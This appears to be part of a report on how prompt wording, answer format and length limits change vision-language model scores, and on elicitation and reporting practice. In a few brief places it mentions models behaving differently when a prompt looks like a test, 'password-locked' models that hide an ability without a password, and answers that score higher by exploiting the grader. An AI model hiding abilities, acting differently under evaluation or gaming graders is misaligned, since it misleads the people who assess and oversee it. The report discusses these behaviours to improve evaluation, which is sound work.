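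The instruction to answer in one word also changed the measured benefit of VCD, a technique meant to reduce invented objects by contrasting the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy. Woo and colleagues found that VCD raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the instruction but by only 1.2 points without it. Someone comparing VCD's benefits across two papers could mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in the technique.

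### A request for concision or a fixed limit

Two instructions that both shorten a reply can affect its content differently. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, asked GPT-4o-mini to describe photographs. To measure how specific each description was, they used another model to score how well it matched its own photograph and 4,999 others, then recorded where its own photograph ranked. "Three girls playing a video game" fits more photographs than a description that mentions their steering-wheel controllers, so its own photograph will tend to rank lower.

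The instruction "Be as concise as possible" made descriptions shorter and slightly more specific, and the right photograph ranked about two places higher on average. With "Do not exceed 200 characters", it ranked about ten places lower than with the first instruction, even among descriptions of the same length.

Kapur and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit may cut descriptions off arbitrarily, while a request for concision lets the model choose what to keep. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and stating a limit in the prompt doesn't by itself cut anything off. The type of instruction explained only about 1% of the variation in rank. The scoring model accepts at most 77 tokens, so the researchers had to leave out longer descriptions, which may affect the comparison with unrestricted replies. The result also covers only one fairly old model.

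A length limit can also reveal something about the answer. In *The Unwritten Benchmark*, Yadav, Yilmaz and Yang (2026) showed models videos of a hand writing a word of two to five letters with a dry pen that left no visible ink. With open-ended prompts, the models often fell back on common words such as "the" and "cat", so the researchers stated the correct number of letters in every prompt.

The letter count is a hint as well as a limit, because it rules out many wrong words. It also suits the scoring, which compares the guess with the true word letter by letter. Even with this help, the models got fewer than 9% of the letters right from silent video, while people got 81%. Since *e* makes up about a tenth of the letters in English, a model that guessed *e* every time might do as well. The letter count may have stopped the stock answers without making the models better at reading the hand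 movements.

### Are long replies less accurate?

Teja and colleagues sorted each model's replies into five groups by length. The table shows average accuracy for the eleven open-weight models.

| Length of reply | Shortest | Short | Medium | Long | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round (%) | 55.8 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Several rounds (%) | 49.3 | 48.4 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 41.0 |

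On average, the longest replies were the least accurate in both arrangements. In a single round, though, medium-length replies did best. The researchers suggest that some of the extra length there is useful reasoning, while in conversations it is mostly hedging. (The table's caption in the paper refers to the length of the evidence, but the text makes clear that the groups are based on the replies.)

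This is a correlation, and length may not be the cause. A hard question can lead to both a long reply and a wrong answer. The groups also combine conditions of different difficulty, so the longest replies may come mostly from the hardest conditions. In conversations, a model could end on a clarifying question and get no credit. An evaluator would have to ask the same questions with and without a length limit to find out whether length itself lowers accuracy.

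Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate model, didn't follow the average pattern in single-round questioning. It scored 81.5% in the group with its shortest replies, 89.8% in the second-longest group and 82.9% in the longest.

### The 26-point gain from brevity

The largest reported benefit of a length limit comes from a text study, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Hakim first gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small and four large models then answered these 115 problems again, both with standard prompts and with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

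| | Standard prompt | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large models (%) | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Small models (%) | 84.4 | 81.3 |
| Gap in points | 44.2 | 14.8 |

The large models' median reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 points. Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much and make errors as a result, and that standard prompts keep them from showing an ability they already have.

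The main flaw is how Hakim chose the problems. Suppose a large model gets 80% of problems right with any prompt, but a different 20% wrong each time the wording changes. On only the problems it got wrong with the standard prompt, its score is 0%. Any new wording will raise that score to 80%, even though the model is no better overall. Hakim's models always chose the most likely token, so repeating the standard prompt would reproduce nearly the same errors, while adding the length limit gave them another chance to answer correctly.

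Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The researcher chose problems on which small models had done well, so their accuracy should have fallen with a new prompt, but it fell by only 3.1 points. The study doesn't show how much of the large models' 26.3-point gain would remain after correcting for selection.

The selection also excludes most of the problems on which the limit could have lowered accuracy. A gain of 26.3 points on the 115 selected problems equals a gain of about 2 points over all 1,485, and a drop of 2.2 points on the other 1,370 would cancel it. Some loss is likely, since the small models' lead on the selected reading comprehension problems grew slightly with the limit, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these problems need the longer reasoning.

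The reversals in the title are also based on few problems. With the limit, the large models overtook the small ones by 7.7 points on 13 mathematics problems, or one problem, and by 15.9 points on 11 science problems, or less than two problems. Two of the four "large" models have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the study's own threshold of 70 billion. Hakim chose the large models partly because they showed the problem more strongly, and describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

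A fair test would use all 1,485 problems, or would select problems with one set of prompts and measure the effect with another. It would compare the prompt that sets a length limit with a reworded prompt of similar length that sets none, and report both how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. It would also check that the automatic grader finds the final answer as reliably in long replies as in short ones.

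Long replies also can't explain every case of a larger model doing worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studies this pattern in vision-language models, and its multiple-choice prompts ask for only a letter and add "Do not explain." If a larger model follows that instruction and still does worse, the cause must be something other than a long visible answer.

### Models that reason before a short answer

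Some models write out their reasoning before giving a separate, short answer. A one-word limit on the answer may not affect that reasoning, so it should harm these models less than models that can only reason in their visible reply. A hard cap on length often covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a model can reach the cap while still reasoning and never give an answer.

There is little direct evidence. Woo and colleagues, Kapur and colleagues, and Hakim all tested models without separate reasoning, so their results may not apply to models with it.

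The closest evidence comes from DatologyAI, which trained small vision-language models on data selected to make them answer briefly. Its four-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per reply and scored 69.1% across 20 benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length, averaged 1,284 tokens, scored 70.4%, and used about 35 times as much computation per correct answer.

Reasoning helped more in the smaller models. At two billion parameters, the reasoning model beat DatologyAI's in four of eight skill groups. At four billion, it won in one group and DatologyAI's model won in four. The two kinds of model also got different questions right, so the short answers aren't simply the long ones with the reasoning removed.

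These results show that a model trained to be brief can be nearly as accurate as one that reasons at length, but not that Qwen3.5-4B would keep its accuracy if a prompt forced it to answer in 30 tokens. The two models differ in their training data, and only 2.2% of their replies overlapped in length, too few for DatologyAI to compare them at equal length. The company was also testing its own method.

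### The same fact in four formats

The format of an answer limits its content as well as its length. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studied this with ConBench, which asks about the same fact in four ways. For a picture of three laptops, the model has to say whether there are three, choose the number from four options, give the number, and describe the picture. The short answers often have a word limit or a required format.

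ConBench has 1,000 images, and its main score is the share for which a model gets the first three questions all right. The best of the 14 models, Qwen-VL-Max, scored only 37.0%, and GPT-4o scored 35.7%. Scores were higher on the half of the benchmark that covers directly visible things such as colours and numbers of objects:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Short answer | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
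| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 79.4 | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 86.4 | 80.7 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| InternVL-v1.2P-40B | 83.7 | 83.2 | 66.6 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 79.3 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 28.3 |

Guessing explains part of the difference between formats. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among n options, its accuracy is

> k + (1 − k)/n

Solving for k to correct for guessing reduces GPT-4o's score to 78.4% on yes/no questions and 72.5% on multiple choice, compared with 64.4% for short answers, where a random guess rarely succeeds. This removes about ten of the 25 points between yes/no and short answers. Strict grading may explain some of the rest, because short answers had to match the expected text closely.

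The low combined scores also come mostly from the hardest format, the short answer. When GPT-4o gave the right short answer, it got both other questions right in 85% of cases (55.0 / 64.4). LLaVA-v1.5-7B did so in 64% of cases.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also found that models gave the same wrong answer in both short-answer and multiple-choice formats on at most 0.5% of the images. They take this as a sign that the models' errors are unstable. But a model can repeat a wrong answer in multiple choice only if that answer is among the options. If it counts five laptops and the options run from one to four, it has to choose a different number.

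GPT-4 judged whether each of a model's three answers agreed with the model's own description. GPT-4o's descriptions agreed with 58.0% of its yes/no answers, 62.5% of its multiple-choice answers and 66.1% of its short answers. Eleven of the 14 models showed the same order. GPT-4 could reply only yes or no, with no separate category for descriptions that left out the relevant fact, so some of the apparent disagreement may be missing detail.

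### Later tests of agreement between formats

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, include ConBench in tests of 11 open-weight models, some of them more recent. They use a different measure, so this isn't a replication of the 2024 scores. They ask a multiple-choice question and then ask about each option separately, for example "Is the object to the left of the knife a plate?" A consistent model should answer yes for the option it chose and no for the others. For option k, the score is

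> √( P(k in multiple choice) × √( P(yes to k) × P(no to the most tempting other option) ) )

and the measure takes the highest score among the options. If a model gives "plate" a probability of 0.9 in multiple choice and 0.8 when asked directly, but also gives "bowl" a 0.5 chance of being right, the score is about 0.75. The measure needs no answer key, which also means that a model can score highly by being confidently wrong in both formats.

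On one set of questions involving negation, InternVL-3.0-8B scored 93.2% in multiple choice but only 54.1% when the researchers combined its yes/no answers about each option. Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, because a mistake on any one option can make the combined result wrong. Still, the researchers conclude that consistency has improved much less than accuracy.

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly in open-ended form and asked them again in yes/no and multiple-choice form. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got at least one of the new versions wrong for more than 15% of these questions. Questions about counting and spatial relations were among the worst affected.

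This result and the higher scores for restricted formats in ConBench can both be true, because Fan and colleagues started only with right answers and so couldn't count wrong answers that became right. On ConBench's visible facts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 24.8 points when it switched from short answers to yes/no, while right answers that became wrong could have lowered it by at most 9.4 points. Guessing alone would correct half of the wrong answers. Starting only with right answers also creates the reverse of Hakim's selection problem, since some of them will become wrong after any change to the prompt.

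Fan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to attention. On GQA, the relevant object received about 19% of the attention with open-ended questions, 12% with yes/no questions and 13% with multiple choice. Changing the form of the question affected attention about three times as much as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No". Raising attention to the object improved accuracy by about 1.3 points on GQA and by 2.0 to 2.9 points on harder visual searches. These gains support the view that attention is one cause, but they are too small to show that it is the main one.

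### What the format does to scores and rankings

In other recent comparisons, too, models usually scored lower on open-ended questions. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), every model scored between 12.0 and 27.7 points lower when it had to name what was in an image without a list of options. Some answers marked wrong may have described a plant disease correctly without using the dataset's name for it. *Dr.V* (2025) used three formats for its 1,000 questions about videos, and every model scored highest on yes/no questions, lower on multiple choice, and lowest on written descriptions.

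A control without the image can help show how much of a score comes from the format. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images and found that many of the remaining right answers came from models repeating an answer that was common in the test. Evaluators comparing formats should run this control in each one, because a fixed answer can be right often in one format and almost never in another.

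The answer format can also change which model comes first. In *PathOPEN* (2026), a test with microscope images of tissue, Patho-R1 ranked first of six models on multiple choice and fifth on open-ended questions. LLaVA-Med ranked fifth on multiple choice and second on open-ended. Six models are too few to establish how closely the two rankings are related in general.

Reply length may have affected the open-ended ranking too, because *PathOPEN* scores those answers by the words they share with a reference answer. The score, F1, combines the share of the reply's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the reply. By the basic formula, if the reference is "red", the reply "red" scores 1, while the equally correct "The kettle is red" scores 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4.

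## What disagreement shows about a model's capability

The way of asking can change which of two models scores higher. Guo, Huang and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B was about nine points more accurate than InternVL3.5-30B-A3B when they asked each question separately, but about nine points less accurate when they put all the questions in one prompt. Neither comparison shows which model is better at reading photographs.

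### Three claims from the same answers

A score can support a claim about performance, capability or reliability. A performance claim describes how well a model does in one stated arrangement. A capability claim describes how well it can do when the evaluator asks in the best way found. A reliability claim describes how often it is right no matter which of several arrangements the evaluator uses. If p(i, j) is the chance that the model answers question i correctly in arrangement j, then

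> performance = the average of p(i, j) over all questions, for one stated j
>
> capability = the highest such average among the arrangements tried
>
> reliability = the average, over all questions, of the chance of being right in every arrangement

The table applies these definitions to the two InternVL models, using the repair and damage rates given earlier.

| | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-30B-A3B |
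|---|---|---|
| Performance, separate questioning (%) | 62.5 | 53.4 |
| Performance, single-round questioning (%) | 50.5 | 59.7 |
| Capability, better of the two (%) | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| Reliability, right in both (%) | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Right in at least one (%) | 68.8 | 67.3 |

The models differ widely in performance, but they are close in capability and even closer in reliability, where their order is reversed. The small gaps in capability and reliability could be due to chance. The last row doesn't measure performance, capability or reliability, because an evaluator could only pick the right arrangement for each question by looking at the answer key.

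Different decisions need different claims about a model. A developer who wants to rule out that a model can work out where a private photograph was taken needs a capability claim. A low score in one arrangement isn't enough, because someone who wants to misuse the model can try many prompts and keep the one that works best. A shop that uses a model to read receipts needs only a performance claim if its software always sends the same prompt, but it needs a reliability claim if its staff type their own questions.

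Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that evaluators pay too little attention to reliability. A model with 90% accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it works alone. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time, so users can learn to avoid those tasks, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The researchers tested 14 models as AI agents and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly.

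The difference between capability and performance resembles one that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s. Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is what the speaker says, including slips caused by tiredness or distraction. A wrong answer, similarly, doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but an evaluator who can dismiss every failure as a slip can never conclude that it does. Evaluators who make a claim about capability should therefore state which ways of asking they tried, so that others can test the claim.

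*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws on the social sciences to treat a capability as a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Scores from different tests of the same construct should rise and fall together across models, which is called convergent validity. For the seven models in the earlier table of repairs and damage, the rank correlation between separate and single-round accuracy is 0.86. The two arrangements therefore seem to measure much the same thing, but they don't agree closely enough to rank two models in the middle of the table.

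### "It failed here, so it cannot"

Written out in full, this inference has two premises:

If a model answers wrongly in one questioning arrangement, and a model with the ability being tested would have answered correctly there, then the first model lacks that ability.

The second premise is often false. Qwen3.5-9B answered 66% of the chart questions correctly when asked directly, but 91% when it read the values in one call and used them in another. Guo, Ren and colleagues point out that in the director experiment, a correct report beside a wrong action doesn't by itself show that the model failed to use what it knew. Hakim's claim that standard prompts hide large models' ability is also an objection to the second premise, but the way Hakim chose the problems makes the size of the effect uncertain.

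METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a way to decide which failures should count. Its guidelines sort them into three types:

| Type | Meaning | Examples from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | Ignoring a simple format, a wrongly set token limit, an ambiguous instruction |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, trouble using earlier information |
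| Tradeoff | A fix helps on some tasks and may hurt on others | Careful checking that uses up the token budget |

METR tells evaluators to repair spurious failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures if an honest attempt to fix them on practice tasks doesn't work.

The director error looks spurious by this standard, since the instruction was ambiguous and one sentence nearly removed it. Writing out evidence before answering a chart question is a tradeoff, because it helped on questions that needed a calculation but made 513 right answers wrong on ChartQA. Errors in conversations are harder to classify. METR lists trouble using earlier information as a real failure, yet repeating the earlier question in the last prompt fixed about four in five errors on ReTurn's Reground tasks, and a user who wanted the right answer could easily do the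 same. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and has not tested whether failures fall into these types.

A more careful version of the inference starts from failure in every arrangement that a serious search produced. That is much better evidence, but it still has limits. If a model gets no right answers in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

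> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 45% for five attempts and 3% for a hundred. The limit also applies only to the arrangements tried. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a better prompting technique could overturn a negative result.

Evaluators can check how good their search is by running it on a model whose ability they already know. METR suggests using a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the search can't bring out the ability the locked model has, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

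### "It succeeded in one arrangement, so it can"

The opposite inference has the same form:

The model answered correctly in at least one arrangement. A model without the ability would not have answered correctly in any of them, so this model has the ability.

Guessing is the simplest reason to doubt the second premise. Suppose a model ignores the picture and guesses afresh in each of five arrangements.

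| Result of pure guessing | Four options | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Right in at least one of five | 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76% | 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% |
| Right in all five | 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1% | 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% |

On 1,000 four-option questions, this model would answer about 763 correctly at least once and about one correctly every time. An evaluator who counted a single correct answer as proof of ability would conclude that the model can answer about three-quarters of the questions.

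Requiring a correct answer in all five arrangements rules out this kind of guessing, but not a fixed habit such as always picking option B. A model with that habit gets the same quarter of the questions right every time, unless the evaluator moves the options around as CircularEval does. The requirement can also underestimate a good model, because one occasional error in five attempts is enough to fail a question.

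The inference works much better for a whole set of questions than for a single one. If a model gets 40% of 1,000 four-option questions right in an arrangement the evaluator chose in advance, guessing is an implausible explanation because it would give 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The model must be getting useful information from somewhere, even if nobody can tell which right answers were lucky guesses.

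That information might come from the prompt rather than the picture. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that an evaluator can get 100% accuracy by putting the answer in the prompt. Teacher forcing came close to this in the five-object test, where correct answers to earlier objects let LLaVA-7B name later objects of the same class almost perfectly. The control without the image, described earlier, can detect when the prompt gives away the answer.

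A repaired answer is also correct in one arrangement. But in the 22-model study, unrelated text repaired about 70% as many errors as questions about the same photograph did. Only the remaining 30% or so of the repairs suggest that asking about the same photograph helped, and there is no way to tell which repairs those are.

The other 70% weren't necessarily guesses. A model that has a 60% chance of getting a question right may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a single failure doesn't show that it knows nothing about the answer. The comparison with unrelated text tests whether the other questions helped. To find out whether the model has any ability on the questions it first got wrong, the evaluator has to compare its success rate on them with the rate expected from guessing.

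### Why the best score is too high

An evaluator who tries several arrangements and reports the highest score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose five arrangements are equally good, and any two of them give different grades on 10% of 200 questions. On average, the highest of the five scores will exceed the true accuracy by about

> 1.16 × √(0.10 / (2 × 200)) ≈ 1.8 points

where 1.16 is the expected maximum of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 61 prompts, the number in *Promptception*, the same calculation gives 3.7 points. With five arrangements and only 20 questions, it gives 5.8. Choosing the best arrangement separately for each question inflates the score far more, and produces the 76% in the guessing example.

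To correct this, the evaluator chooses the arrangement on one set of questions and reports its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the reported score is an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen arrangement works. It may still be lower than what the model could do, because the evaluator may not have tried the best arrangement, or may have tried it and chosen another.

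*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the questions used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Image tests should be split by image, because two questions about the same photograph aren't independent.

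Holding out questions makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator kept 25 of the 100 photographs in the 22-model study for the final score, that score would be based on about 400 questions. For a model with 76.5% accuracy, the 95% interval would be about ±6.6 points, compared with ±3.3 with all the photographs, after allowing for correlation between questions about the same image. The guidance describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more than the share. An evaluator choosing between only three arrangements could probably tune on fewer photographs and keep more for the final score.

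An outside organisation can also keep the test questions secret. According to Defense One (2026), NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation tests models on unseen data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers can't tune their prompts to questions they have never seen, though they can still tune them to similar ones.

Because published scores often come from carefully chosen prompts, Ismithdeen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to drop the best and worst 10% of their prompts and average the rest. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, InternVL2.5-1B's score fell from 50.0% with the basic prompt to 43.6% with the trimmed average, while GPT-4o's rose from 53.5% to 55.5%. The trimmed average summarizes typical performance well, but it doesn't estimate capability, since it leaves out the best prompts,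 or reliability, since it leaves out the worst ones and ignores which answers changed.

### A defect of the model or of the test

When a model's scores depend on the question format, the model may be unstable, or the test may be grading the same knowledge differently. The strongest case that the test is responsible comes from research on text models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven text models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 differently worded templates.

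Some common scoring methods never ask the model to write an answer. They compare the probabilities that it gives to the listed options and take the highest. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and a language model judged whether it matched the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper says accuracy still varied by 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. It probably means 1.7.)

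Rankings also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rising from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open-weight models. The judge didn't always need to be a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, rankings had a correlation of 0.96 whether answers were scored by a language model or by fixed rules that recognised equivalent expressions.

The same paper also contains evidence that automatic grading doesn't explain all of the disagreement. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. The grade was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, 88% on SimpleQA and only 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, but it also means that, even with human graders, the answers to more than a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once.

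However, twelve templates give an answer many chances to change. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the model's usual result, about 73% of questions would show no change across all twelve. The study didn't measure the noise floor. Its results fit a model whose totals and rankings are stable while individual answers sometimes change. The "artifact" reading therefore holds for many of the published swings in scores but is weaker for single questions.

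Replacing fixed rules with a judge can also move the sensitivity from the tested model to the grader. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judge models the same items with two differently worded instructions, and ran each version twice. They measured

> agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

so that ordinary noise would not count as an effect of wording. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges had to rate the coherence of a summary from one to five. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a reworded instruction changed which of two responses a judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases, though this test used only ten questions and two judges.

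These tasks are harder than checking an answer against a key. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies with a GPT judge as with a Gemini judge. A judge that is given the right answer probably adds little error on a question such as how many cups are in a picture, but it may add more when it grades descriptions of an image.

The image studies support both readings. Strict matching and different chances of guessing correctly explain part of the gap between formats in ConBench, and an ambiguous request explains most of the director error. But InternVL3-8B lost 12 points in the 22-model study even though the answer format stayed the same, and two models in ReTurn apparently kept choosing outdated answers, which would still be wrong with lenient grading or a clearer answer key.

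An evaluator can often find the cause by reading the replies whose grades changed. If both replies say the same thing in different words, the grading was wrong. If one of them correctly answers another reasonable reading of the question, the question was ambiguous. If the model describes four cups when questioned one way and three when questioned the other, its answer did change.

To support a claim about capability, the evaluator should remove errors that come from grading or ambiguous wording, because they don't reflect what the model can do. Ambiguous wording may still belong in a test of reliability if real users write that way.

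Many benchmarks don't make these checks easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, including some that take images. About 21% required structured output such as JSON, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review recommends testing separately whether a model can follow the format, and allowing retries to distinguish formatting errors from failures at the task. But a retry should follow only a malformed reply, because a retry after a wrong answer gives the model another guess.

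The international guidance warns that a model may behave differently when the prompt contains signs of a test. A numbered list of sixteen questions about one photograph looks more like an exam than a single question does, so this could also explain some of the differences between arrangements. None of the image studies described here tested this idea.

### What elicitation guidance recommends

Published guidance agrees that evaluators need to search actively for good prompts and settings before making a claim about a model's capability. METR tells them to use the best-performing version of a model and to let it reason before it answers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also aims to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. It cites research in which elicitation improved results about as much as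 training with five to twenty times more computation. It also tells researchers to report both the techniques that worked and those that failed.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that each model needed its own tuning, since some responded well to worked examples and others were sensitive to temperature. The international guidance recommends grading every model the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. By that standard, a fair comparison of the two InternVL models' capability uses separate questions for one and a single prompt for the other.

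The guidance covers rounds and images in much less detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines multi-turn evaluations in its glossary as a way to mirror real use, but gives no advice on how many rounds to use or how many questions to put in a prompt. METR wrote its guidelines for agents that work through many steps, and mentions images only to say that developers may have better ways of using them. Evaluators of vision-language models therefore have to extend the advice themselves. The results in earlier sections suggest that the search should at least include separate questioning, a recap at the end of a conversation, and separate calls for reading and reasoning.

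Recommendations on using the best of several results vary by task. For written questions, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually collected five answers to each and averaged the grades. They add that the best of the five may be more informative for some risks, if the evaluator makes sure that the higher grade comes from a better answer and not from exploiting the grader. For agents, the AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass@k as the institute's main statistic in pre-release tests. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

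Pass@k makes sense when guessing almost never works and success is easy to recognize. Someone trying to break into a computer can make ten attempts and will know if one succeeds. A person who asks five times how many cups are in a photograph, and gets both three and four, doesn't know which answer to believe. On four-option questions, random guessing would also score 76% on pass@5.

Choosing among several answers is legitimate if the model or another program does so without the answer key. For example, a user could also take a majority vote over five arrangements. The accuracy of that vote measures the performance of the whole procedure, and the report should describe it that way.

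### What a report has to state

A benchmark's name doesn't fully specify how a model was tested. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses GPQA-Diamond to show that evaluators run the same benchmark with different prompts and sampling settings. In image tests, evaluators also make choices such as what resolution to use and whether to put the image before the question.

Every report should therefore give the model version, the complete prompt, the image settings, the number of questions per prompt and the number of rounds. It should also say whether the history contained the model's own replies, what limited the length of the answers, whether the model reasoned first, and how the evaluator graded the results. Beyond that, each claim needs its own evidence:

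| Claim | What the report has to add |
|---|---|
| Performance | The average over repeated runs, with an interval that allows for several questions per image |
| Capability | Every arrangement tried, including the discarded ones; how the evaluator chose among them; a score on images that played no part in the choice; the score that guessing would give |
| Reliability | Which arrangements the test covered and why they resemble real use; the share of questions right in all of them; the noise floor |

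A claim that a model *lacks* an ability also needs evidence that the search could have found it. The evaluator might show that the same procedure brought out the ability in a comparable model or in a password-locked one.

In the published results, InternVL3-8B answered 62.5% of the questions correctly when asked one at a time, without written reasoning and in a fixed short format. On 44% of the questions, it was right in both arrangements the researchers compared, though without a noise floor some of the difference may be chance. These results don't show that 62.5% is the most it can do, because the researchers weren't searching for the best arrangement.
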